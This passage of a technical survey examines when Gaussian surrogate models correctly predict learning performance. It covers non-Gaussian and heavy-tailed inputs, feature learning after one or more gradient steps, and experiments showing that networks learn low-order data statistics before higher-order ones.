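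For logistic regression, matching the full covariance is not enough in general, because the shape of the score's distribution also matters. In simulations, Pesce and colleagues found that alignment made the single-Gaussian prediction wrong for logistic regression too.

If there are more samples than dimensions, the ridge correction disappears as the penalty goes to zero. Without a penalty, stretching the inputs along c does not change the least-squares predictions, because the weights compensate.

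Pesce and colleagues also replaced the labels of real images with the output of a randomly chosen linear teacher, which removes any systematic alignment. When the images were passed through a random feature map, the test errors on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and grey-scale CIFAR-10 matched the Gaussian predictions. Without a random feature map, the test error of least squares on CIFAR-10 clearly deviated from the predictions, both for raw pixels and for wavelet scattering features.

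The training error matched in every case, but this agreement is automatic for unpenalised least squares with more samples than features, as it was with random labels. Pesce and colleagues attribute the mismatch in test error to clusters with different covariances. The random feature map had apparently made these covariances more alike.

### When the informative features are not Gaussian

In ordinary classification, the label is the class itself, and the natural surrogate has one Gaussian per class. Mai and Liao show that even this more detailed surrogate can fail. They build each input as a linear combination of p independent factors,

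zₖ = y·sₖ + eₖ,

where y is the class, +1 or −1, and eₖ is noise with variance 1. A few factors are informative, meaning that sₖ is positive. For all the others, sₖ is zero.

Mai and Liao prove that the Gaussian surrogate gives the correct training and test performance if and only if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian. The distribution of the uninformative factors has no effect in the limit. In one experiment, they used 600 samples with 200 factors, only one of them informative. The score within each class was Gaussian when the informative factor had Gaussian noise and the other 199 had uniform noise, but not when they swapped the two kinds of noise.

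The classifier averages over the many uninformative factors, but the informative ones receive large individual weights. With one informative factor, the score for an input of class +1 is approximately

m + ψe + σz,

where e is the noise in that factor and z is Gaussian. Suppose m = √2 and ψ = 1, and compare coin-flip noise, e = ±1, with Gaussian noise of the same variance. If σ is 0.25, the classifier makes 2.4 per cent errors with the coin and 8.5 per cent with Gaussian noise. If σ is 1, it makes 17.4 per cent errors with the coin and 15.9 per cent with Gaussian noise. The surrogate can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

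Squared loss only partly avoids this problem. Mai and Liao prove that a classifier trained with squared loss on the original data has the same limiting accuracy, on any given test set, as one trained on the Gaussian surrogate. But the surrogate also replaces the test data with Gaussian data, so it still predicts the wrong error rate.

The same result means squared loss cannot take advantage of non-Gaussian structure in the informative factors. Mai and Liao compared it with logistic loss on 800 samples in 200 dimensions. When the main informative factor had coin-flip noise, logistic loss was more accurate, even against squared loss with its best penalty. On the equivalent Gaussian mixture, logistic loss had no advantage. Earlier work had proved squared loss optimal for high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, so anyone relying on the Gaussian model would have chosen the less accurate method for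 the coin-flip data.

### Inputs of very different lengths

Even with squared loss, replacing the data by Gaussians can give the wrong answer when the lengths of the inputs vary widely. Suppose each input is a Gaussian vector whose coordinates all have variance 0.1 or all have variance 1.9, with equal probability. The mean is zero and the covariance is the identity matrix, so the Gaussian that replaces the data is isotropic.

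Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2023), in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, derive formulas for regression on inputs of this kind using the replica method. For unpenalised least squares with n samples in d dimensions and label noise of variance σ², the test error in excess of the noise is vσ², where v solves

average of vΔ/(1 + vΔ) = d/n

and Δ is the random variance, with average 1. With two samples per dimension, v is 2.29 for this example and 1 for the surrogate, so the surrogate predicts less than half of the true excess error. Half of the samples have small inputs and carry little information about the weights.

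With ten samples per dimension, the values are 0.122 and 0.111. As n/d grows further, both excess errors approach σ²d/n, so the mismatch disappears. This holds for other distributions of Δ with finite average variance.

When Δ is occasionally very large, the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in Gaussian data. If the average of Δ is infinite, the inputs have no covariance matrix, so no Gaussian surrogate exists. In this case, the error of ridge regression falls faster than d/n if the label noise has finite variance, because the occasional very large inputs give measurements of the target with relatively little noise.

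Replacing the data by Gaussians can also change which ridge penalty is best. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2023) studies two clusters whose points have random variances. For two equally large Gaussian clusters, the error keeps falling as the penalty grows, so the best penalty is infinite. For a non-Gaussian pair with the same means and covariances, the best penalty is finite.

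Mai and Liao note that El Karoui's earlier results for ridge regression allow Gaussian data to replace the original data as long as each input keeps its random scale. This fix resembles that of Wen and colleagues. The error depends on the distribution of the scale, but not on that of the coordinates it multiplies.

A related failure occurs in tensor networks, which are models from quantum physics that represent a very large array of numbers as a network of small arrays. *Gaussian Universality and Its Breakdown in Tensor-Network Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Yu, 2026) studies chains of random matrices with one matrix multiplication per site. The outputs of these chains become Gaussian as the matrices and the number of sites grow. If the matrices stay small and only the number of possible states at each site grows, outputs that measure one site become Gaussian, but outputs that measure every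 site do not.

In the extreme case of 1-by-1 matrices, an output that measures every site is a product of independent Gaussian variables, one for each site. With two sites of variance 1, the output's average fourth power is 9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian of the same variance. This result concerns the Gaussian-process limit of random models, not the replacement of training data. It is another case where making a model larger does not make its outputs Gaussian, here because the random terms multiply rather than add.

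### A checklist

One can check for most of these problems before relying on a Gaussian prediction. Plotting the trained model's scores on fresh inputs, separately for each class, shows whether they are Gaussian. A histogram of the feature vectors' lengths shows whether their scale varies too much. The Gaussian prediction is likely to fail under the conditions below.

| Condition | Does squared loss protect the prediction? | What the surrogate should retain |
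|---|---|---|
| The target depends on a few directions, and there are enough samples and features to learn more than its linear part | Yes, if both the training and the test loss are squared | Those directions and their low-degree polynomials |
| The target lines up with the centres of clusters | Yes for squared error, if the covariance includes the spacing of the centres | One Gaussian per cluster |
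| The features that distinguish the classes are non-Gaussian | Only the trained classifier, not its predicted error rate | The actual distribution of those features |
| The model puts large weights on a few non-Gaussian coordinates | Usually, for squared test error | Those coordinates |
| Feature vectors differ widely in length | No | The length of each vector |

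## Does universality survive when a network learns its own features?

The failures described so far all arise in models with fixed features. When a network learns its features, training also changes the first layer, and whether a Gaussian model still works depends on which part of the system the Gaussian variables replace. One can replace the raw inputs and train the same nonlinear network on Gaussian data, which can still give the right answer through much of training. One can also replace the outputs of the hidden layer, which is called Gaussian equivalence. In the proportional limit, this stops working once the network uses its features to learn a nonlinear function.

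Hu and Lu's proof of Gaussian equivalence relied on two properties of an untrained first layer. Its weights are independent of the data, and its neurons' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the curvature of the activation function adds almost nothing to the covariance between neurons. Training undermines both properties, because the weights come to depend on the training samples and many neurons' weight vectors move towards the few directions that determine the labels. For two ReLU neurons with an overlap of 0.5, the linear approximation to their covariance is 14 per cent too low, and this error does not shrink as the dimension grows.

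Theorists usually avoid the first problem by training the hidden layer on one set of samples and fitting the output weights on a fresh set. They can then study the second problem on its own.

### One gradient step

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, worked out what a single step of gradient descent does to the first layer. Their network has p neurons and computes

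f(x) = (1/√p) Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x),

where each weight vector wⱼ starts in a random direction with length about 1, and each output weight aⱼ has a typical size of 1/√p. The inputs are isotropic Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the loss is squared error. At the start the output is close to zero, so the error on each sample is nearly the label itself. One step of size η on the first layer, with the output weights held fixed, then changes the weights to approximately

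wⱼ + ημ₁aⱼg, with g = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where μ₁ is the average slope of the activation function.

Every neuron moves along the same vector g, but by a different amount, so the step adds a rank-one matrix, called a *spike*, to the random weight matrix. The vector g is the average of the inputs weighted by their labels, so it points partly along the linear part of the target and partly in a random direction. For example, if the label is ξ·x, where ξ has length 1, and there are four samples per dimension, the part of g along ξ has squared length 1 and the random part has squared length 0.25.

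The spike must be strong enough to stand out from the random weights. With as many neurons as input dimensions, the largest singular value of the initial weight matrix is 2. A spike of strength 2, measured by ημ₁‖g‖, raises this to 2.5, and the corresponding singular vector lines up with the target. If its strength is below 1, the largest singular value stays at 2 and its singular vector carries no information about the target.

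### Small steps and large steps

If η stays fixed as the network grows, each neuron moves by only about 1/√p of its length, or a hundredth when there are 10,000 neurons. The step adds about 1/p to the overlap between two neurons, far less than the 1/√d overlap between random directions, so the neurons stay nearly perpendicular. Ba and colleagues prove that after any fixed number of such steps, the random features equivalence still holds with the trained weights in place of the random ones. The proof covers odd activation functions and ridge regression on fresh data.

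If the target and the activation both have a linear part, one small training step still lowers the test error below that of the untrained features with the same penalty, for any number of samples per dimension. But the surrogate is a noisy linear model, so the network cannot beat the best linear predictor. In simulations, the Gaussian predictions matched the measured errors early in training. Ba and colleagues also found that the equivalence can fail with longer training, and their theorem does not cover a number of steps that grows with the dataset.

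If η grows in proportion to √p, each neuron moves a distance comparable to its own length. Neurons then overlap substantially, Gaussian equivalence breaks down, and the network can learn a nonlinear function.

The error function erf, an S-shaped curve much like tanh, gives an example in which one can follow this through. Suppose that the target is erf(ξ·x), and that the network also uses erf as its activation. The variance of this target is 0.465, and no linear function of the input can reduce the squared error below 0.040. After a large step, take the neurons whose weights have gained a component s along ξ. Each of them receives s(ξ·x) plus a contribution from its random initial weights, which behaves like independent Gaussian noise. Averaging their outputs gives

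E[erf(s(ξ·x) + z)] = erf(s(ξ·x)/√3),

where z is a standard Gaussian variable. If s is √3, the average reproduces the target exactly. Because the output weights aⱼ vary, some neurons receive about the right s whatever the constant in the step size. Ba and colleagues prove that ridge regression on these features has an error that falls in proportion to d/n, with no floor at 0.040. Their bound does not guarantee an advantage for every combination of activation and target, and they expect that most combinations need more than one step.

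*Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) gives a more precise description by replacing the trained network with a random features model that has a spike added to its weights. The paper derives sharp formulas for this model's test error in the proportional limit, and they closely approximate the error of a network after one large gradient step. The model can fit non-polynomial functions along the spike, whereas the untrained network can express only linear functions.

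In *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) prove that the features are equivalent to a noisy linear model whose coefficients depend on the input's component along the spike, much as in the conditional Gaussian equivalent of Wen and colleagues. Once that component is fixed, the network is equivalent to a linear model in the input's other directions.

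The targets z₁ + z₁z₂ and z₁ + z₂z₃ illustrate the difference, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are three coordinates of the input. Both have variance 2, and a linear predictor leaves an error of at least 1 on both. The gradient step points along z₁ in both cases. For a fixed value of z₁, the product z₁z₂ is a linear function of z₂, so the network can learn it. The product z₂z₃ is nonlinear even with z₁ fixed, and the error on the second target stays at 1 or above. As expected, in simulations in 256 dimensions, one step greatly reduced the error on the first target but gave no improvement over random features on the second.

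### How many samples a direction costs

The gradient step above finds a direction because the target has a linear part. Without one, the average of yᵢxᵢ is zero and g contains only noise. The *information exponent* ℓ of a single-index target measures how hard its direction is to find. It is the lowest degree above zero that appears when the target is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials in ξ·x. Dandi and colleagues call it the leap index.

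When a network trains on one fresh sample at a time, its random initial weight vector has an overlap of about 1/√d with ξ. Each sample pushes the weights towards ξ by an average amount proportional to the overlap raised to the power ℓ − 1, plus noise of order 1. The average push therefore starts at about d^(−(ℓ−1)/2), and detecting it under this noise takes about d^(ℓ−1) samples. For ℓ = 1, the average push is of order 1 from the start, but estimating the d coordinates of ξ still takes about d samples.

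Dandi and colleagues compare this with a single large step, in which the network uses all its samples at once. The counts below omit constant factors. The counts for training on one sample at a time come mainly from 2021 work by Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath.

| Target, with t = ξ·x | Information exponent | Samples, one at a time | Samples, one large step |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(t, 0) | 1 | d | d |
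| t² | 2 | d log d | d² |
| t³ − 3t | 3 | d² | d³ |

In 1,000 dimensions, finding the direction of the cubic target takes about a million samples when training uses them one at a time, and about a billion when it uses them all in a single step. A smoothed version of stochastic gradient descent needs only about d^(ℓ/2) samples, or roughly 32,000 for the cubic target. The single step needs more data than the other two methods, but many machines can compute it in parallel.

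With d^ℓ samples, a kernel learns only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree at most ℓ. A network may need as many samples to find ξ in a single step, but the remaining problem is then one-dimensional, and the network can learn the rest of the function along ξ with few additional samples.

Targets that depend on several directions are harder to learn in a single gradient step. Any linear part of the target dominates the gradient, so all the neurons turn towards one direction however much data there is. In a simulation with d = 512 dimensions, Dandi and colleagues first subtracted an estimate of the linear part from the labels. The network then learned further directions, and did better than a quadratic kernel, once the number of samples approached d².

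Taking more steps can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Dandi and colleagues prove that, with a fresh batch of order d samples at every step, each step can add directions in which the target is linear once the directions already learned are held fixed. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂² has this staircase structure. The network learns the direction of z₁ + z₂ in the first step. Because z₁² − z₂² equals (z₁ + z₂)(z₁ − z₂), the target is then linear in z₁ − z₂, and the network learns that direction in the second step. Changing one sign, to z₁ + z₂ + z₁² + z₂², removes the staircase. The quadratic part becomes half of (z₁ + z₂)² plus half of (z₁ − z₂)², which has no linear term in z₁ − z₂, so the network cannot learn the second direction in any fixed number of steps with batches of this size. The proof assumes polynomial activations and targets.

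### Inputs with a preferred direction

All these counts are for isotropic inputs, where only the labels give information about which directions matter. Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, asked when such structure makes a learned feature useful. Their network has many layers but no activation function, so it can represent only linear functions, though its training is still nonlinear. They take one gradient step in the infinite-width limit, then fit ridge regression to the features of a chosen layer.

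Let K be the matrix of inner products between the training inputs, divided by the dimension. After the step, the corresponding matrix for layer ℓ is

K + (η²s_ℓ/n²) K y yᵀ K, with s_ℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ²,

where ℓ now counts layers and y is the vector of labels. The added term is again a spike aligned with the target, and it grows quickly with depth: s_ℓ is 1, 5 and 14 for the first three layers.

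Ridge regression on the new features gives the old prediction multiplied by a constant of at least 1. This scaling restores the useful large-variance directions to about the right size, because the ridge penalty shrinks them least. It leaves the other directions shrunk and also amplifies noise.

Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that, for isotropic inputs, no combination of step size and penalty beats ordinary ridge regression with its best penalty. The same holds if the inputs have one direction of large variance but the target does not depend on that direction.

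The learned features can help when that direction also carries the signal. Suppose the variance is 1 + γ along one direction and 1 along all others, the target has coefficient ρ along the high-variance direction, and the label noise has variance σ². With γ = 10 and one sample for every five dimensions, the learned features provably help when ρ²/σ² is between about 0.13 and 0.48. As γ grows, the upper limit disappears and the lower one falls to about 0.06.

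Ba and colleagues found an improvement after one small step on isotropic inputs. This is consistent with Bhandarkar and Hanin's result, because Ba and colleagues compared the features before and after the step at the same penalty and at finite width, and proved that the improvement vanishes as the network becomes very wide. A large step can still help a nonlinear network by letting it learn functions that a linear network cannot represent. But Bhandarkar and Hanin's result does mean that experiments on isotropic data can underestimate what feature learning gains from the structure of the inputs.

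### Training on non-Gaussian inputs

All of these results use Gaussian inputs. In *Universality of High-Dimensional Scaling Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Gheissari and Jagannath (2025) ask whether training follows the same course on other data. They study networks with a fixed number of neurons, trained on one fresh sample at a time with a step size proportional to 1/d. The input coordinates are independent and have the same variance, with means that depend on the class. Examples include two-layer networks that classify clusters or learn multi-index targets.

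A few *summary statistics* describe the state of such a network: the inner products of the weight vectors with one another and with the target directions or class means, together with the output weights. For Gaussian data in high dimension, these statistics follow a set of ordinary differential equations. Gheissari and Jagannath prove that they follow the same equations for any input distribution with the same means and variances and enough finite moments. The result covers the whole course of training, for any number of steps that is a fixed multiple of d, and implies that the test error evolves in the same way.

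The theorem requires the initial weights and target directions to be spread over many coordinates. Each training step depends on the data only through a few scores such as w·x, and the error in treating these as Gaussian is at most proportional to Σ|wᵢ|³. This sum is 0.01 for an evenly spread vector of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions, but 1 if the vector has a single non-zero entry.

Most of the proof shows that training does not concentrate the weights on a few coordinates. Apart from a small error, the average update to the weights on each coordinate is at most proportional to their current size, so over a number of steps proportional to d they can grow only by a constant factor. The loss does depend on the input distribution for some weights, but training stays in a region where this dependence is negligible.

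Gheissari and Jagannath also give two cases in which universality fails. In the first, the weight vector starts with its entire length on one coordinate, and the task is phase retrieval, where the label is (ξ·x)² and ξ is spread evenly across the coordinates. At the start, the average push on the length of the weights is proportional to E[x₁⁴] − 1, which is 2 for Gaussian inputs and 0 for ±1 coin flips. The two training runs therefore separate immediately, except possibly at one learning rate where another term could cancel the difference.

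The second failure occurs even when the weights are perfectly spread out. If the information exponent is 2 or more, a random start lies very close to a point where the differential equations predict no movement. The network escapes only through fluctuations of size 1/√d, which the equations ignore. For a target that combines the quadratic and cubic Hermite polynomials, Gheissari and Jagannath prove that inputs with a non-zero third moment add a drift of the same size. The early random search for the target direction therefore follows a different law than it would with Gaussian inputs. The universal equations describe training only after the network has a noticeable overlap with the target, and for hard targets most of the training time is spent before that point.

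The information exponent depends on the input distribution. If ξ lies along a single coin-flip coordinate, t is always +1 or −1, so t³ − 3t equals −2t. The cubic target is then linear, so its exponent drops from 3 to 1.

The proof needs independent coordinates, and neighbouring pixels or words are far from independent. Gheissari and Jagannath describe independence as an important assumption to relax. The theorem also doesn't cover networks trained with several passes over the same data.

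### Spikes that carry no signal

In a network with many neurons, most of the first-layer weights lie in directions unrelated to the target. Theorists often treat this component of the weights as isotropic noise. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* shows that this component does not stay isotropic, even when the inputs are isotropic. The paper studies two-layer networks whose width grows with the input dimension, trained on one fresh Gaussian sample at a time.

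Each sample moves all the neurons along the same input vector, by amounts that depend on the current error. The error depends on the target's value for that sample, so the amounts are correlated across neurons. These correlated movements accumulate into spikes in directions perpendicular to the target. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 ReLU neurons and 2,000 steps, the largest eigenvalue of the weights in these perpendicular directions was about 63, whereas the initial spectrum ended at 4. It accounted for about 5.5 per cent of the variance in these directions.

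The extra structure increases the variance of the network's predictions. In simulations, freezing the directions of the irrelevant part gave a lower test error than training them. The paper constructs a simpler training process that tracks the irrelevant part through its covariance. It proves that the test error of this process matches that of stochastic gradient descent in the limit. So a Gaussian description of these weights can still work, but only if its covariance changes during training. The proofs require a smooth activation, so the ReLU results are numerical.

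### Networks trained to the end

One step, or a number of steps proportional to d, is a small part of ordinary training. Many theorists describe a fully trained network with a Bayesian approach, which weights each possible setting of the network by how well it fits the data. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, explain that a very wide network with limited data then becomes a Gaussian process whose hidden representations do not depend on the labels. If the number of samples grows with the width, the representations adapt to the labels. In one theory the kernel changes only by an overall factor, and in another its shape can also change.

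*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on networks whose width and number of training samples are both proportional to the input dimension d. Even when every layer is trained, these networks are equivalent to well-regularised kernels, and so to linear models. Most of their parameters are not needed to fit the data, and nothing forces the network to learn the target's features.

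Barbier and colleagues therefore let the number of samples grow as d², in proportion to the number of parameters. A teacher network with random weights and the same architecture as the student labels Gaussian inputs. The student is given everything about the teacher except its weights. They use the replica method and related tools to calculate the lowest error any learner could achieve.

With enough data, the student goes through a *specialisation transition*, where its neurons begin to match individual neurons of the teacher. Deep networks have one transition per layer, starting with the layer nearest the input. Random features models cannot specialise in this way. In one comparison with 150 inputs, the teacher and student each had 75 hidden neurons and about 11,000 parameters. A random features model with about 34,000 features still had a higher error than the optimally trained student.

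Training may not reach this optimum in practice. The experiments that matched the predicted curve started the student close to the teacher's weights. From other starting points, training algorithms can settle on worse solutions, which the theory also predicts. Whether this happens depends on the target, particularly on whether its output weights are discrete.

For networks with a quadratic activation function, a Gaussian equivalence of the features may survive full training. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, study a student and a teacher whose widths are proportional to the input dimension d, with the number of samples proportional to d². The output of a quadratic network is a linear function of the matrix xxᵀ − I, where x is the input. In 100 dimensions, this symmetric matrix has 5,050 distinct entries,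 all computed from the 100 coordinates of x. The Gaussian surrogate replaces it with a symmetric Gaussian matrix that has the same covariance. Training is still nonlinear, because the student adjusts its weight vectors and its output depends on products of their entries.

Martin and colleagues conjecture that training on the surrogate and on the original data gives the same results in the limit. They support this with simulations and a theoretical argument. For the surrogate, they derive the final error, a double-descent peak when the labels are noisy, and the number of samples needed to recover the teacher exactly. These derivations rely on some unproved simplifying assumptions.

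The conjecture can hold despite the failure that Wen and colleagues found at the same scale of d² samples, because their single-index target depended on one direction, while the quadratic teacher here depends on a number of directions proportional to d. As the teacher gets wider, its signal approaches a Gaussian one, like that of the random polynomials for which the surrogate predicted the errors correctly.

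Quadratic networks also learn features only in a limited sense. Rotating the teacher's weight vectors among themselves leaves every label unchanged, so no amount of data can identify the individual neurons. This rules out the specialisation that Barbier and colleagues found for other activations.

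## Do deep networks use more than means and covariances?

Most of the theory of feature learning assumes Gaussian inputs. Photographs are not Gaussian, but a network might still learn only from their means and covariances. Researchers have tested this by training deep networks on Gaussian copies of image datasets and measuring how well the networks recognise the real images. Early in training, these networks do as well as networks trained on the originals, but later they fall far behind.

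The Gaussian copies lack *higher-order cumulants*, which measure dependence among three or more pixels that means and covariances do not account for. These cumulants are all zero for Gaussian data. For a single variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the third cumulant is the average cube and the fourth is the average fourth power minus 3. A fair coin with values +1 and −1 has a fourth cumulant of −2.

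### Training on copies of a dataset

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on three artificial copies of the dataset. They started every run from the same initial weights and tested every network on real CIFAR-10 images. The table shows how long training on each copy gave the same test accuracy as training on the original images.

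| Copy | How it was made | Steps with equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | One Gaussian per class, with that class's mean and covariance | About 50 |
| GAN images | One generative network per class | About 1,000 |
| CIFAR-5m | A diffusion model, with labels from a pretrained classifier | About 2,000 |

With 128 images per step, 50 steps cover 6,400 images, or about an eighth of the training set. The full run lasted 200 passes through the data, or about 78,000 steps, so the Gaussian stage was very short. The training after that stage also matters a great deal. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* that removing the higher-order cumulants from the training images lowered some networks' final accuracy by up to 65 percentage points.

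Refinetti and colleagues call this order of learning the *distributional simplicity bias*. They conjecture that any classifier with adjustable parameters, trained by stochastic gradient descent, relies on statistics of increasingly high order as it trains. They found the same pattern in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

The experiment does not show that networks learn third-order cumulants first and fourth-order ones next. Showing this would require a copy of the dataset that matches its cumulants up to third order and has only zero cumulants above that. No such distribution exists, because a distribution with any non-zero cumulant above second order has infinitely many. The GAN and diffusion copies are closer to real photographs than the Gaussian mixture is, but nobody knows exactly which cumulants they reproduce.

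The Gaussian stage may arise because networks start from random weights. A random weighted sum of many pixels is nearly Gaussian, so an untrained network would be insensitive to anything beyond the pixels' means and covariances. To check this, Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, whose weights were large and strongly correlated. It learned faster, but the copies stopped matching in the same order.

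They also tested whether the network leaves the Gaussian stage because it discovers clusters within a class. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two, and made one copy of the data with two Gaussians and another with ten. A small convolutional network trained on either copy at first matched the accuracy of one trained on the real images. The ten-Gaussian copy led to higher final accuracy, but the match lasted the same number of steps with both copies. The network therefore probably left the Gaussian stage because it had begun to use higher-order cumulants.

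### Three stages in a single neuron

The conjecture came from a calculation for one neuron with a sigmoid activation and squared loss. The inputs of each class fill a rectangle in two coordinates, and the other coordinates are Gaussian noise. A straight line can separate the two rectangles perfectly. Refinetti and colleagues expand the average gradient in powers of the weights and examine the classifier that each order produces.

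At the lowest order, the weights grow along m, the difference between the two class means. At the next order they settle in the direction

S⁻¹m,

where S is the covariance within the classes. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to noisy features. For example, suppose that the class means differ by 1 in each of two uncorrelated features, with variances 1 and 0.25. The difference of means weights the features equally, while the discriminant gives the second feature four times the weight of the first. If the classes are Gaussian, this lowers the error from 18.6 to 13.2 per cent.

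The quadratic terms add no new information about the rectangles. The cubic terms add a correction that depends on the fourth-order cumulants within each class and turns the boundary towards the line that separates the rectangles. This correction is zero for Gaussian classes, so a neuron trained on a Gaussian copy of the rectangles stops at the linear discriminant, while one trained on the original data reaches zero test error.

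The neuron's boundary is a straight line throughout training, and the line improves as the neuron uses more detailed statistics. The distributional bias therefore differs from the tendency of networks to learn linear functions before nonlinear ones.

In this calculation, the Gaussian theory predicted the neuron's test error correctly at the start of training but failed once the higher-order cumulants began to improve the classifier. Refinetti and colleagues conclude that, if their conjecture is right, Gaussian equivalence should always describe an early period of training. The calculation is hard to extend even to two-layer networks, so for deep networks the support for this conclusion comes from the experiments on copies.

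### Testing on artificial images

Two networks can reach the same accuracy using different information. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) therefore reversed the design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones throughout training.

Some of the test images matched the means and covariances of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. Without limits on pixel values, this *maximum-entropy* distribution is Gaussian. Other versions kept pixel values within the permitted range, and others also matched third-order statistics. A network that uses only means and covariances should classify all of these images correctly.

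The team made other test images by editing real photographs of one class to have the mean and covariance of another. They used *optimal transport*, which finds the edit that changes the images least on average. For a single pixel, the edit is a shift and a rescaling. If the pixel's brightness has mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1 among aeroplanes, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 among trucks, an aeroplane's value of 0.8 becomes 0.7. For whole images, a matrix replaces the rescaling factor.

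A network that recognises aeroplanes by their shape should still classify the edited pictures as aeroplanes, and should label them "truck" much less often than the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. Early in training, every architecture assigned edited images to the new class far more often than that. On CIFAR-10, a ConvNeXt network assigned over 40 per cent of them to the new class after 1,024 of its 65,536 training steps. A gentler edit changes the distribution of each pixel separately. A picture of a Pekinese dog given the pixel statistics of goldfish in this way still clearly shows a dog. This edit had its greatest effect after about 512 steps and little effect after about 4,096.

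The maximum-entropy images gave a similar result. Accuracy peaked first on images that matched the real images' distribution for each pixel but had no correlations between pixels, and peaked later and higher on images that matched the real covariances. On some datasets, networks early in training classified the images made of independent pixels more accurately than real ones. By the end of training, accuracy on the artificial images had often fallen below 10 per cent. Network size made little difference to how accuracy changed during training.

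The late decline was small on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A single Gaussian for all of MNIST produces grey smudges, but using a separate mean and covariance for each digit, and limiting the pixel values, produces recognisable digits. A network can therefore classify these images correctly whether or not it uses higher-order statistics. On CIFAR-10, where the artificial images look nothing like their classes, the decline shows that means and covariances are no longer enough for the trained network, though the network may still use them.

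These tests have mostly used small images for practical reasons. A 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, so its covariance matrix has about 150 million entries. Refinetti and colleagues left ImageNet for later work because their method would need a generative model for each of its 1,000 classes.

The same order of learning appears in denoising. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a U-Net to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 images and tested it on real images and on samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. For about 1,000 steps, the loss was the same on both. After that, it was lower on the real images, where the network could use correlations that the Gaussian samples lack. They found the same sequence with photographs of faces.

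### Word pairs and longer patterns

Text has an equivalent of pixel covariances in the frequencies of token pairs. Each token can be represented by a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. Multiplying the entry for "New" at one position by the entry for "York" at the next, then averaging over many texts, gives the frequency of "New York" at those positions. Belrose and colleagues prove in general that the moments of such lists are the frequencies of *n-grams*, meaning combinations of n tokens. Single-token frequencies correspond to means, and pair frequencies to second moments.

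They then tested Pythia language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on random text that matched the training data's frequencies of either single tokens or adjacent pairs of tokens. The loss on this text reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps, earlier for single tokens than for pairs. It then rose until about step 1,024, as the models came to depend on patterns missing from the random text.

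The loss then fell again, unlike in the image experiments. In the 12-billion-parameter model, this fall coincided with better predictions towards the end of a sequence, which suggests that the model was inferring the statistics of the random text from the text itself. Belrose and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. In smaller models, the loss on random text rose once more late in training.

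Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied patterns involving more tokens. They made copies of the TinyStories dataset using a simplified transformer whose depth limits how many tokens can interact. With n layers, it can represent interactions among up to 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, so two, four and six layers give limits of 3, 9 and 33.

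Rende and colleagues trained a standard BERT-type transformer on the original stories and tested it on the copies. The loss stopped improving after about 10,000 steps on the three-token copy and after about 30,000 on the nine-token copy, but was still falling at 100,000 on the 33-token copy. A small GPT model trained to predict the next token also learned the low-order patterns first. However, the sampler made the copies by starting from real stories and replacing one token at a time, and the researchers cannot rule out that some of the original correlations remained.

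None of these experiments establishes why networks learn low-order statistics first. *Position*, a 2026 paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, cites evidence that language models form a small subnetwork for word pairs early in training. But it points out that networks may learn the most common patterns first, and that these may happen to be of low order in natural data. Separating these explanations requires data in which a pattern's order can be varied without changing how common it is.

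### Edges and phases

Natural images contain regions of slowly changing brightness with sharp boundaries between them. A Gaussian copy can have the same covariance, including its power-law spectrum, but lacks these boundaries. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025), two philosophers of science, argue that deep networks generalise well because real images have this kind of structure, and that the networks must be detecting correlations among more than two pixels. They criticise classical learning theory, which allows the data to have any distribution.

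Fourier analysis writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase that fixes the position of its crests. If the statistics of a collection of images are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine the covariances, and the phases affect only the higher-order cumulants. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, combined the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph. The result looks like a noisy picture of the bird.

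They also trained a two-layer network to distinguish small patches of cotton from patches of lace. Early in training, swapping the phases of the two classes in the test images did not affect the network's performance. Later it did, so the network had moved from relying on amplitudes to relying on phases.

Convolutional networks trained on photographs develop edge detectors known as Gabor filters in their first layer, each responding to a short edge at a particular place and angle. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) relates these filters to *independent component analysis* (ICA), an older method that uses no labels. ICA first rescales the data so that the covariance is the identity matrix, then searches for the direction w for which w·x is least Gaussian. On patches of photographs, it finds filters much like those of a trained network. Principal component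 analysis, which uses only the covariance, instead finds waves that extend across the whole patch.

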